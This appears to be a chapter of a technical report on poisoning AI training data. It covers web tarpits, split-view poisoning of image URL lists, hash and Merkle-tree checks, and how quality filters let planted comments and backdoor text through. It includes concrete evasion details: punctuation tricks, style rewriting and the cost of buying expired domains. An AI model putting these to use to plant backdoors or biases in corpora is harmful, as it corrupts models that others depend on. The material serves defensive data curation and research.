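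Layout can strongly affect whether a tarpit's pages pass a filter. The blogger's home-made tarpit had survived FineWeb unusually well, at 69.1%. To find out why, the team copied its page format, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one property at a time. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised survival under FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions. DCLM rejected every page in both versions. C4 removed about half the pages for an unrelated reason. The team had trained its generator on Darwin's writing about sexual selection, so the text contained words on C4's blocklist.

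DCLM's full pipeline keeps only 0.1% of Poison Fountain text, but this depends on rules that run before its quality classifier. On its own, the classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. One of the earlier rules, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, accounts for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed. It also removes genuine manuals, because text laid out like technical documentation is full of stray symbols. Poison Fountain's developer could probably get around the rule by generating plain prose.

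The filters were no better at detecting poison that other researchers had shown to work. The team tested three published attacks, on a review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot, and compared each poisoned document with its clean original. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and were sometimes higher for the poisoned documents.

The study advises developers to verify facts, program behaviour and imported interfaces. However, its results suggest that checking imports would do little, because Poison Fountain's code had fewer unresolved imports than real code (3.0% against 10.0%). Language models are not yet a substitute for human reviewers either. Six models given the annotators' instructions had agreement scores between 0.16 and 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human annotators.

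### Reaching a crawl is not the same as changing a model

The CISPA team trained no models, and its results do not show that a decoy has altered one. The 250-document result does not carry over directly, because those documents all repeated one trigger, whereas every defect the annotators confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. Scattered errors do not teach a model any particular habit. Fourteen captures in six months are also far too small a share of a corpus to make a model worse in general. Commercial crawlers may have collected much more, but their operators do not publish what they fetch.

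The way Poison Fountain distributes its output poses a more serious risk. A site owner who forwards requests to the service lets its developer decide what the site serves to crawlers. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without site owners doing anything. The developer could just as easily replace the scattered errors with one repeated trigger. There is no sign that the developer plans this, but an intruder who took over the service could do it too.

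### What a collector can do

The easiest way for a crawler to avoid decoys is to obey a site's requests to stay out. *Nepenthes tarpit* describes a site whose robots.txt bars all crawlers from the whole site, so it can trap only crawlers that ignore the file. The forum plugin adds its decoy pages to robots.txt by default. It also marks its links "nofollow", a standard request not to follow them. AI Labyrinth does the same with its links, according to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, and Cloudflare does not show them to crawlers it has verified.

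Some traps also catch crawlers that obey robots.txt. The robots.txt suggested in Miasma's documentation disallows only a few named search engines, so CCBot would enter the trap. The public Nepenthes maze leaves its generated pages open to all crawlers. Poison Fountain's own server returns generated text for every address, including robots.txt, and crawlers by convention treat a file with no valid rules as permitting everything. A crawler could instead treat such a file as a warning and skip the host. Honouring robots.txt refusals also means losing the text behind them, including a good deal of reputable journalism.

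Silvers's logs show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a crawler obeys robots.txt. GPTBot fetched the file five times while making about 151 million requests, but OpenAI's search crawler fetched it almost 195,000 times, and the two crawlers may share the result. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, fetched it about 245,000 times while making 63 million requests. Silvers doesn't report that his file barred any crawler, so these figures are not evidence of violations.

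Another protection is to limit how many pages a crawler fetches from one site, how many links deep it goes and how long it stays. The CISPA team ran a crawler on a local copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler ran out of pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests. The time limit matters because a slow tarpit can hold a connection open for a long time while serving few pages.

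Such limits have to apply to the whole registered domain. Silvers spread his pages over many subdomains, and more than a dozen of them received around ten million requests each. He suspects that bots give each subdomain a separate allowance. Like a cap on documents per domain, any such limit also cuts short the crawling of large legitimate sites. It doesn't remove pages fetched before the crawler reaches the limit, or protect against a site that serves a single poisoned page.

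A crawler can detect a tarpit earlier by examining its generated links. An ordinary site runs out of new addresses as the crawl proceeds, while Iocaine kept producing 4.37 new ones for every request. A collector can track that rate for each host, and can also look for links that the page's styling hides and for clusters of pages that no outside site links to. The crawler already has most of this information, so these checks need little extra computing. Their main drawback is false alarms, because online calendars and shop filters also generate endless addresses. Somebody has to review the flagged hosts or accept losing some legitimate ones. The checks also miss decoys served at ordinary addresses, for example by a reverse proxy, and Cloudflare says it intends to make its own links harder to spot.

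To detect cloaking directly, a collector has to fetch the same page under two identities. The first request uses the crawler's declared name and usual address, and the second, soon afterwards, uses an ordinary browser on an unrelated network. The collector extracts the main text from both copies and measures how much of it they share. It should also compare the links, because AI Labyrinth adds hidden links without changing the visible page. Rotating headlines and recommendations can make uncloaked pages differ too, so the collector needs to repeat the first request to measure this normal variation. The repeat can also help detect Poison Fountain, which returns different content every time.

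The addresses for this test should come from a sitemap or from other websites. If the crawler found the addresses inside an Iocaine maze, the browser will get garbage too, and the two copies may agree. The comparison also fails on sites like Silvers's, which generates each page from its address and so returns the same invented text to everyone. A site can also defeat the test if it recognises the second visitor as part of the same operation.

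Fetching everything again would at least double the cost of a crawl, so a collector would sample. If a site serves decoys on one page in twenty, a sample of 59 pages has about a 95% chance of including at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{59} \approx 0.95$$

Most sites would contribute far fewer than 59 pages to any sample of practical size. Rechecking 1% of a two-billion-page crawl means another 20 million fetches, not counting repeats, all in a browser, which is slower than a plain download. Ethically, the test should also be limited to sites that permit crawling, because a crawler that disguises itself to view pages it isn't allowed to visit is doing what provoked the tarpits.

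A builder who starts from Common Crawl cannot control how the crawler behaved, but can look for decoys by comparing each site's captures with earlier crawls. If a site had 300 pages in every crawl for five years and has 40,000 this month, or if the text at a previously crawled URL has changed completely, the builder can hold back the new material until someone has reviewed it. This requires an index of past crawls but no new requests. Comparing the capture with the live page is less useful, because the page may have changed for legitimate reasons since the capture. Comparison with earlier crawls also flags legitimate redesigns and changes of ownership, and it cannot detect decoys on a site that is new or has served them since its first capture.

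## Fixing the content: URL lists, hosted snapshots and hashes

A builder can compare a page with earlier captures only because Common Crawl keeps a copy of what it collects. The makers of many large image datasets keep no such copy and instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. The alternative is a hosted snapshot, a stored copy that every user downloads from the same place. Developers get FineWeb and Dolma this way.

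The best-known list is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It contains more than 5.8 billion image links, each paired with a caption, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on it.

### Why builders publish lists

Dataset makers usually release links instead of pictures because of copyright. Most pictures on the web belong to somebody, and a dataset maker that only links to them does not distribute copies. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the pictures to measure how well each one matched its caption, then discarded them. The makers of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, also released only links, so every user has to scrape the web again, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out.

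Size is another reason to distribute a list instead of a snapshot. One LAION-5B download with *img2dataset*, the most popular tool for downloading such lists, took ten machines a week and produced 240 terabytes, according to the tool's PyPI page. Lists also make removals easier. If a photographer takes a picture down, nobody who later downloads the dataset from a list will get it, whereas the host of a snapshot would have to delete its own copy. In either case, people who downloaded the picture earlier still have it.

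When a dataset is a list of URLs, the original sites, many of them public institutions, pay to serve the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) gives this as one reason for hosting its own images, which it can do because they are in the public domain. But its 12 million images are only about 0.2% as many as LAION-5B has. Openly licensed images also need extra work because, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which introduces a hosted collection of them, they rarely come with the captions that an image generator needs for training.

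### When the download differs from the original

Links stop working over time, so two people who download the same URL list at different times get different datasets. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that less than 90% of the images in its CommonPool-based datasets could be downloaded, and that its models fell slightly short of the published reference results.

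Sites may also return an error page under an image's file name. *Theia* (2026) describes a download system for Incidents1M, another dataset of image links. To guard against such errors, the system gives a file its final name only after checking that it arrived complete. When a link fails permanently, the system takes another from the list until it has exactly 100,000 valid images, but somebody who repeats the process next year will get a different set. A complete file may also not be the picture that somebody originally labelled.

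An attacker can exploit that last gap deliberately. In split-view poisoning, the curator sees a harmless image at an address, and the user who visits the address later receives something else. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an outsider could arrange this. The buyer of an expired domain gets control of every address under it, as well as its reputation. The team looked up the domains in ten published datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They later added three newer datasets. A selection:

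| Dataset (release year) | Images on expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Image hashes, as of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the team's warning |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the team's warning |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual hashes only |
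| LAION-2B-en, part of LAION-5B (2022) | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the team's warning |
| OBELISC (2023) | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |

For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). A new list is not much safer. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because collecting it had taken nearly a year, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

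The buyer of a domain can change the images but not the captions. To test whether changing images was enough for an attack, the team picked captions in LAION-400M that mentioned a chosen object, such as an apple, and replaced 1,000 of the matching images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered copy classified the picture as the chosen object for 60% of the targets. The team found no sign of such an attack on the two datasets they examined.

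### Checking each item against a hash

The remedy for split-view poisoning is ordinary integrity checking:

1. The curator downloads item $x_i$ and computes its hash $h_i = H(x_i)$, using a strong hash function such as SHA-256.
2. The curator publishes $h_i$ in the list beside the address and caption.
3. A user later downloads whatever the address returns, $x_i'$, and computes $H(x_i')$.
4. The user keeps the item if the two hashes are equal and discards it otherwise.

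A new domain owner can still serve a different file, but the user will discard it. The check works only if the curator is honest and computed the hash before any attack. Ideally, the curator computes it during the original collection, from the same file that was matched to the caption. LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B only in March 2023, in response to the poisoning study. Since it had discarded the original images, those hashes presumably describe the images the sites were serving by then. If somebody had swapped an image before then, the replacement would now have a valid hash.

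Checking exact hashes also rejects many images that have changed for harmless reasons, since a site alters the hash whenever it resizes, crops or re-encodes a picture, or uploads a sharper version. Carlini's team had the original 2018 files for Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded the images again from the same URLs in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, had changed, so strict checking would have left a user with a third of the dataset.

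Almost none of those rejections would have stopped an attack. The team searched the larger domains in this dataset for any that had changed owner and now served visibly different images. They found one, bought by a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. The five-year gap makes this a severe test, and a newer list would presumably lose less data. LAION told the team that it made hashes optional for LAION-400M because of the data loss.

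A perceptual hash summarises a picture's appearance, so a resized copy produces the same or nearly the same value. COYO-700M came with such hashes. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and the study concludes that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. They may still help detect accidental replacements, such as error pages and advertisements.

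A user could combine the tests by accepting every image whose exact hash matches, and accepting the rest only if they look the same and the domain's registration has not changed since the curator made the list. This would recover many of the legitimate images that exact hashes alone would reject, while still blocking a buyer of expired domains. It would not stop someone who broke into a site without changing its registration, and it would wrongly reject some images from sites whose owners let a registration lapse and then renewed it. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works at scale.

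### Whether anyone checks

Hashes protect a dataset only if users check the downloaded files against them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, had hashes before the study but no official download tool. Carlini's team looked at the six most popular third-party scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The PubFig script required a separate step to do so.

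After the team contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool had hashes from the start. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, labels the hash column "Safeguard for data poisoning". Three other datasets that appeared after the first version of the attack paper, including OBELISC, still had none.

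The team also added hash verification to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to domains they had bought for the study, but verification is off by default. According to the tool's PyPI page, the option is for users who want to be "extra safe", and some of the images it rejects are still good.

By default, the tool resizes every picture, so the saved file no longer matches the published hash. But it also records the SHA-256 hash of each file as it arrived, so users who didn't check the hashes during the download can compare those records with the published list months later without downloading anything again.

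The documentation's example uses MD5, an older and weaker hash function. Known attacks let one person create two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker who supplied the original image could give the curator a harmless version and later swap in a poisoned one. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers, warns that an attacker may also be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's, but known attacks do not make this practical when somebody else created the original. Using SHA-256 instead prevents an undetected swap and takes little extra computation.

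False rejections nearly disappear with a hosted snapshot, because nobody has a legitimate reason to resize or re-encode the stored files. A mismatch means a damaged download or tampering. In *File checksums*, the Hugging Face user jwkirchenbauer asked for a list of hashes for Dolma, and a staff member replied that the platform already stores each large file under its SHA-256 hash. Comparing a download with that hash detects transmission errors, but an intruder who controls the host could replace both the file and the hash. A user should therefore get the hash through another channel, such as the paper that describes the corpus, or check a digital signature on it.

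### One hash for ten billion documents

A builder could hash an entire corpus as a single file, but then nobody could check one document without having all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four documents, $d_1$ to $d_4$, the builder first computes a hash for each, $h_i = H(d_i)$. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes the results:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad r = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

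where $\|$ means writing one value after the other. The last value, $r$, is the root. Changing one letter of $d_3$ changes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$ and finally $r$.

To prove that $d_3$ is in the corpus without showing the checker the other three documents, the builder supplies $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The checker hashes $d_3$, combines the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the outcome with the published root.

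Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. For 10 billion documents, $\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33.2$, so a proof needs up to 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kB at 32 bytes each. The builder has to store or recompute the 10 billion document hashes, which take 320 GB, but a checker needs only the 32-byte root.

The tree protects only what goes into the document hashes. For *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) changed the labels of 48 trucks to "car" among about 9,600 street recordings and trained a vehicle classifier on them. The classifier mistook 95.7% of test trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. A tree built from the audio files alone would not have revealed the change, so Dahme includes each label in the hash. For an image list, the hash should also include the caption. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes the source, the licence and a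 hash describing the preprocessing, so that nobody can change a document's recorded origin without detection.

A builder with private data can publish the root without revealing the documents. The builder should add a secret random value to each document before hashing it, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does in its commitments. Otherwise, anyone who receives a proof could guess the contents of the neighbouring document and check the guess by hashing it.

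Publishing the root before training makes later changes to the corpus detectable. If a model turns out to have a backdoor and an investigator asks for its training data, the developer could delete embarrassing documents and present the rest as the original corpus. A previously published root would reveal the deletion, because the edited corpus produces a different root. The same comparison detects changes an intruder makes to the files after the builder has finished. In Dahme's design, the trainer recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it differs.

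The root should go into a public, append-only log. Carlini's team recommends similar transparency for lists because a compromised maintainer could otherwise send one customer an altered dataset with matching hashes. The altered dataset would fail verification if everyone checked against the same public entry.

A published root does not prove that the developer trained on that corpus and nothing else. *OVIG* (2026) partly addresses this by also committing to the starting model and the training rules, so that a committee can reconstruct the data order and replay parts of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recently seen examples unusually well, which helps a verifier detect whether a particular example was in the training run. Both approaches need training records that commercial developers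 rarely share.

### Correcting a fixed dataset

Fixing a dataset's content causes problems when some of it must be removed. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 live links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets the same day, noting that European data protection law required immediate deletion of such data. It did not publish a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, until 30 August 2024.

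LAION (2024) put the hashes from March 2023 to an unplanned use, comparing them with more than 16 million hashes of known abuse material from two child protection organisations and with a further list from Thiel. This allowed it to remove 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. The tallies for the separate lists add up to a higher figure, 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list.

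LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to material that its partners knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. However, an exact hash doesn't match a copy that a site has resized or re-encoded, which is also why the poisoning check rejects harmless copies. The dataset could therefore have included undetected altered versions of known images.

When links are deleted from a public list, anyone with the old version can compare it with the new one and see what is missing. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, this comparison would have produced a directory of suspected abuse material. LAION also removed a much larger group that its safety classifier and keyword filters had flagged. The less heavily filtered of the two new versions drops about 65 million pairs, so only about one in 29,000 removed links was among the 2,236. Holders of the old dataset can delete all the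 removed links from their own copies without learning which ones were illegal.

However, nobody could force them to do so, and correcting the list does not affect models that have already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel also wanted "tainted models" withdrawn. Stanford had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. That version remained easy to obtain until the week of the reissue, when the company Runway ML took it down.

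The withdrawal also affected research that depended on a stable dataset. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled a filtered subset of the reissue because the original release was no longer available, and kept only links that still worked. Studies using the 2022 list and studies using the reissue may both describe their data as LAION-5B, although the contents differ.

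A builder can reduce this confusion by giving each release its own root and keeping the old roots on record. With a Merkle tree, the builder can also delete a document but keep its hash. Proofs for all the other documents in the old release then still work, and the hash helps other people find and delete their copies. Deletion is more urgent for a hosted snapshot because the host has the file, whereas LAION distributed only links to images.

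### A live crawl has no trusted original

All these checks require an earlier version that there is reason to trust. For Conceptual Captions 3M, the 2018 files serve that purpose, because an attacker who buys a domain in 2023 cannot change them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* notes that Common Crawl has no equivalent "golden" snapshot. Web pages also change so often and so much that a change alone is little reason for suspicion. An attacker who knows when snapshots are taken can edit a page just before one, which is a particular risk for Wikipedia.

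A builder can still hash the crawl as it arrives, which prevents split-view poisoning for anyone who uses the stored copy. Hashing doesn't protect against text planted before the capture, such as the gibberish comment under the brake article.

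## Quality filters and what poisoned text gets past them

Quality filters, which corpus builders run on extracted text, are the first control that examines the words of a captured page. Builders designed them to produce better models, and any protection against poisoning is a side effect.

### Rules and classifiers

The simplest filters are fixed rules about the form of a document. Dolma 3 has rules on document length, word length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words, and it requires at least two common English words such as "the" or "of". Other pipelines also check punctuation, which is why adding full stops got so much tarpit text through FineWeb. These rules catch a page of random characters, which breaks several of them, but may let through a neatly written casino advertisement. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, lists gambling pages, advertising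 and text written for search engines as grammatical but worthless material that rules leave in.

Many builders therefore add a quality classifier. DCLM's uses fastText, a program that learns a set of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages them over a document and turns the average into a score. The DCLM team built its filter in four steps:

1. It gathered 200,000 positive examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and half from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each forum example joined a question to its highest-rated answer.
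2. It took 200,000 random web pages as negative examples. Nobody had judged these pages to be bad.
3. It trained fastText to tell the two groups apart. A new document's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the positive examples.
4. It scored the whole pool of documents and kept the top 10%.

The threshold is relative, so the filter keeps a tenth of the pool however good or bad the pool is. The team chose this threshold by training 7-billion-parameter models on the filtered data and averaging their scores on 22 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. *DataComp-LM* reports a score of 41.0 for keeping 10%, 39.8 for 15% and 38.7 for 20%. Using a more traditional set of positive examples, a mix of Wikipedia, books and other web text, gave a score of 37.5. None of these comparisons involved poisoned text.

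Builders use such a crude program mainly because it is fast. The MoganBert-TR team's more accurate neural classifier handled about 96 documents a second, while a fastText model trained to imitate it handled about 8,880. At those rates, one machine would need more than three years to score Dolma 3's 9.7 billion web documents with the neural classifier, but less than two weeks with fastText. The DCLM team also asked a language model whether each page was informative, well structured and free of harmful content. Filtering this way produced a weaker model than filtering with fastText, and the team decided it cost too much to test at a larger scale.

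### What the score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what a classifier of this kind rewards. If it separates the two groups as well as possible, document $x$ gets the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{+}(x)}{p_{+}(x) + p_{-}(x)}$$

where $p_{+}(x)$ is how likely the document is among the positive examples and $p_{-}(x)$ is how likely it is among ordinary web pages. A document scores well if it resembles the positive examples and is unlike most of the web. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the document is true or why somebody wrote it. The team concludes that such scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject. With some sets of positive examples, very strict filtering even made models worse at predicting the positive examples themselves.

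Quality classifiers can give individual documents strange scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's. The document it ranked highest was a single sentence about a fashion label that had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies. The paper suggests that the classifier may also give lower scores to news articles because they are not written as questions and answers.

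Changing a document's style can be enough to get it past a quality filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change only the presentation. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5, including the one used to select FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb. All three gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, 5% to just over 7% of the documents rose from 2 or below to at least 3, a common threshold for keeping a page.

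Part of the problem comes from the language model whose ratings were used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Students who rated 100 documents by the same criteria scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. The researchers had picked the documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. The rewriting model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions.

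Anyone can download several of these classifiers and test text against them. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus that reuses DCLM's classifier alongside one of its own, so text written to score well on one public classifier may be more likely to get into more than one corpus.

### How often a planted comment reaches a corpus

Dolma 3's filters judge a page as a whole, and a comment is usually a small part of it. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how often a planted comment gets through. It multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

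$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

For the first probability, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment section. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

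| Step | Share that passes | Left from a million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, which gives the overall inclusion rate of about 0.13%. Document-level deduplication did not change the result. The earlier estimate of roughly 190,000 attempts for 250 documents follows from these factors:

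$$\frac{250}{0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 186{,}000$$

However, that figure counts every crawled page as an attempt, including the 96.6% that have no comments. A program can skip those pages at almost no cost. If only pages with comments count, the first factor drops out:

$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

The smaller figure is a better guide to how many comments an attacker would have to post. Some comment sections require an account. In a separate tally, whose page counts do not match the main sample, the team found that about 23% of pages with comments had a form open to anyone. An attacker would therefore have to search more pages, but not post more comments.

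Even so, 6,300 is probably too low for a real attack. The stored pages contained only comments that had passed the sites' spam filters and moderators, and HalfLife has no step for that screening. The team acknowledges that a stored page may not show the protections on a site's server. A crawler also has to return to the page while the comment is still there. The 5.5% comes from fluent comments, while the figure of 250 comes from documents that Souly and colleagues ended with hundreds of random tokens, and filters would probably reject more of those documents.

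Planted comments passed the filters at a rate of 5.5%, which was not significantly different from the 7.2% for pages with their natural comments, so the poison does not explain why most were removed. Many pages fail because they are not in English, and an attacker can avoid this by commenting only on English pages. A 37-word comment is about 50 tokens, or roughly 4% of the average page that DCLM's extraction tool produces, so it can hardly change the page's score. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia still scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. Repeatedly rewording comments in response to the filters' results did not significantly improve their survival.

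If a filter passes 5.5% of planted comments, about 4,500 must reach it for at least 250 to get through, on average. HalfLife covers only one pipeline, though, and others may be stricter. DCLM's classifier keeps a tenth of the pages that reach it, whereas Dolma 3's passed nearly half of the comment pages that reached it.

Automatically placed advertisements never reach the filters. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in the same crawl, and none of the slots contained a text advertisement. About 93% were empty placeholders, because a browser fetches the advertisement only after the page loads. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames that the text extraction could not read. The few slots with readable text contained only automatic suggestions from Google or stray code. This result doesn't cover sponsored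 articles or press releases, which publishers put directly in the page.

### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues used comments of this kind to plant a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed questions and answers favouring, for example, Citroën over Renault into the training data. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

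| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the lowest dose had a clear effect on the largest model. Little of that effect remained after tuning. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, so a difference of two or three points may be noise.

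These comments labelled the question and answer as turns in a conversation with an assistant, and a filter could easily look for those labels. The team therefore tried a version without them. It worked about as well as the labelled version before tuning, but after tuning it had no effect on the largest model.

The lowest dose, 0.001%, is also far more than 250 comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in HalfLife. At HalfLife's survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments on suitable pages to create a preference, and tuning would then remove most of it.

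### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This can also destroy poison, because the model tends to drop text that makes no sense. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in separate sets of about 260 to 310 documents, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The rewriting removed nearly all the crude poison. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and a planted habit of repeating the prompt survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, since a faithful paraphrase keeps what a sentence claims. Harmful answers tied to a trigger survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger itself survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting would break most of those backdoors but leave most of the harmful text in the corpus.

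Running a language model over an entire corpus takes far more compute than running fastText, and the model may introduce errors of its own. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that a Wikipedia-like style raises classifier scores, so a builder who rewrites pages before filtering would keep more poor ones. Filtering the original text first avoids this.

### Unnatural text and fluent text

Quality classifiers have worked well against text that looks nothing like normal writing. The secret-response poison in *Winter Soldier* includes phrases such as "famous of Climate article discusses, fulfil to a better the way". When Bouaziz and colleagues ran an NVIDIA quality classifier over their poisoned data, it rated every planted text as low quality. They had not tried to make the text natural, so the result does not show that a filter would stop more natural-sounding poison.

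The team also suggests filtering by perplexity. The planted texts averaged 8.6, but it gives no figure for ordinary documents, so it is unclear whether a threshold could separate the two.

Fluent poison is much harder to filter out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, studied small fine-tuning datasets rather than web crawls. Quality selection removed many openly harmful examples, but harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training scored about the same as ordinary data. Poison written to score well mostly survived even very strict selection, and it still made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Strict selection can also increase the share of harmful examples in the remaining data, because it sometimes discards good examples faster than harmful ones.

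In all these experiments, whether poisoned text got past the filters depended mainly on how natural it looked. The evidence that a few hundred documents are enough is strongest for the gibberish backdoor, but its text is also the easiest to filter out. Planted claims pass far more easily, but in the small models that Graf and colleagues trained, they needed more text and faded during tuning. None of these studies shows that as few as 250 fluent poisoned documents can pass through a web pipeline and still work after the model is tuned.

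### What a curator can do

Graf and colleagues recommend either removing comments before extracting a page's text or filtering them separately. Removal would be fairly easy, because about 85% of the pages with comments run on the publishing software WordPress, and a few extraction rules could cover most of them. But removing all reader contributions would also delete good writing, such as the kind of forum replies found in half of DCLM's positive examples.

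Scoring each comment separately would keep the useful ones, and a gibberish comment could no longer pass the filter just because it appeared under a good article. The builder would need a classifier that works on short text, which may be hard to get. The MoganBert-TR team's first attempt discarded legitimate short documents. A fluent false claim would probably still pass. The builder could also give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account, but this would lose some honest text from small sites.

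Comparing a crawl with earlier ones can reveal decoys, and it can also show which comments are new. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages with new comments. Most new comments will be harmless, so a builder could hold them back until the next crawl and keep only those still there. This gives moderators time to delete spam, but it does not help with abandoned blogs where nobody moderates the comments.

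Builders should also test their filters on text written to get past them. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), a report on a Polish language model, provides some precedent. Its team read 1,000 documents to check the filter's threshold and used synthetic bad text made for the purpose. To test for poisoning, a builder could plant harmless comments in a private copy of the crawl, such as praise for an invented company or a nonsense phrase followed by random words. The builder would then run the full pipeline, count how many planted comments survive each step, and delete any that remain before training.

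If none of $n$ planted test documents survives the filter, the builder can be about 95% confident that the true survival rate is below $3/n$. Showing that a filter catches the 97.5% needed when 10,000 poisoned documents reach it therefore takes at least 120 test documents with no survivors. Showing that it catches the 99.975% needed when a million reach it takes at least 12,000. A clean result applies only to the kind of text the builder planted, so fluent claims and gibberish need separate tests.

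## Deduplication: when it removes poisoned documents and when it favours them

Deduplication compares documents with one another, whereas quality filters score each document separately, even if an attacker made 250 of them from one template. Builders adopted deduplication because repeated text wastes training time and makes models reproduce their training data, but it also removes poisoned documents that an attacker has simply copied. Its effect on a more careful attack depends on how the builder defines a duplicate, which copy stays, and whether the number of copies later influences training.

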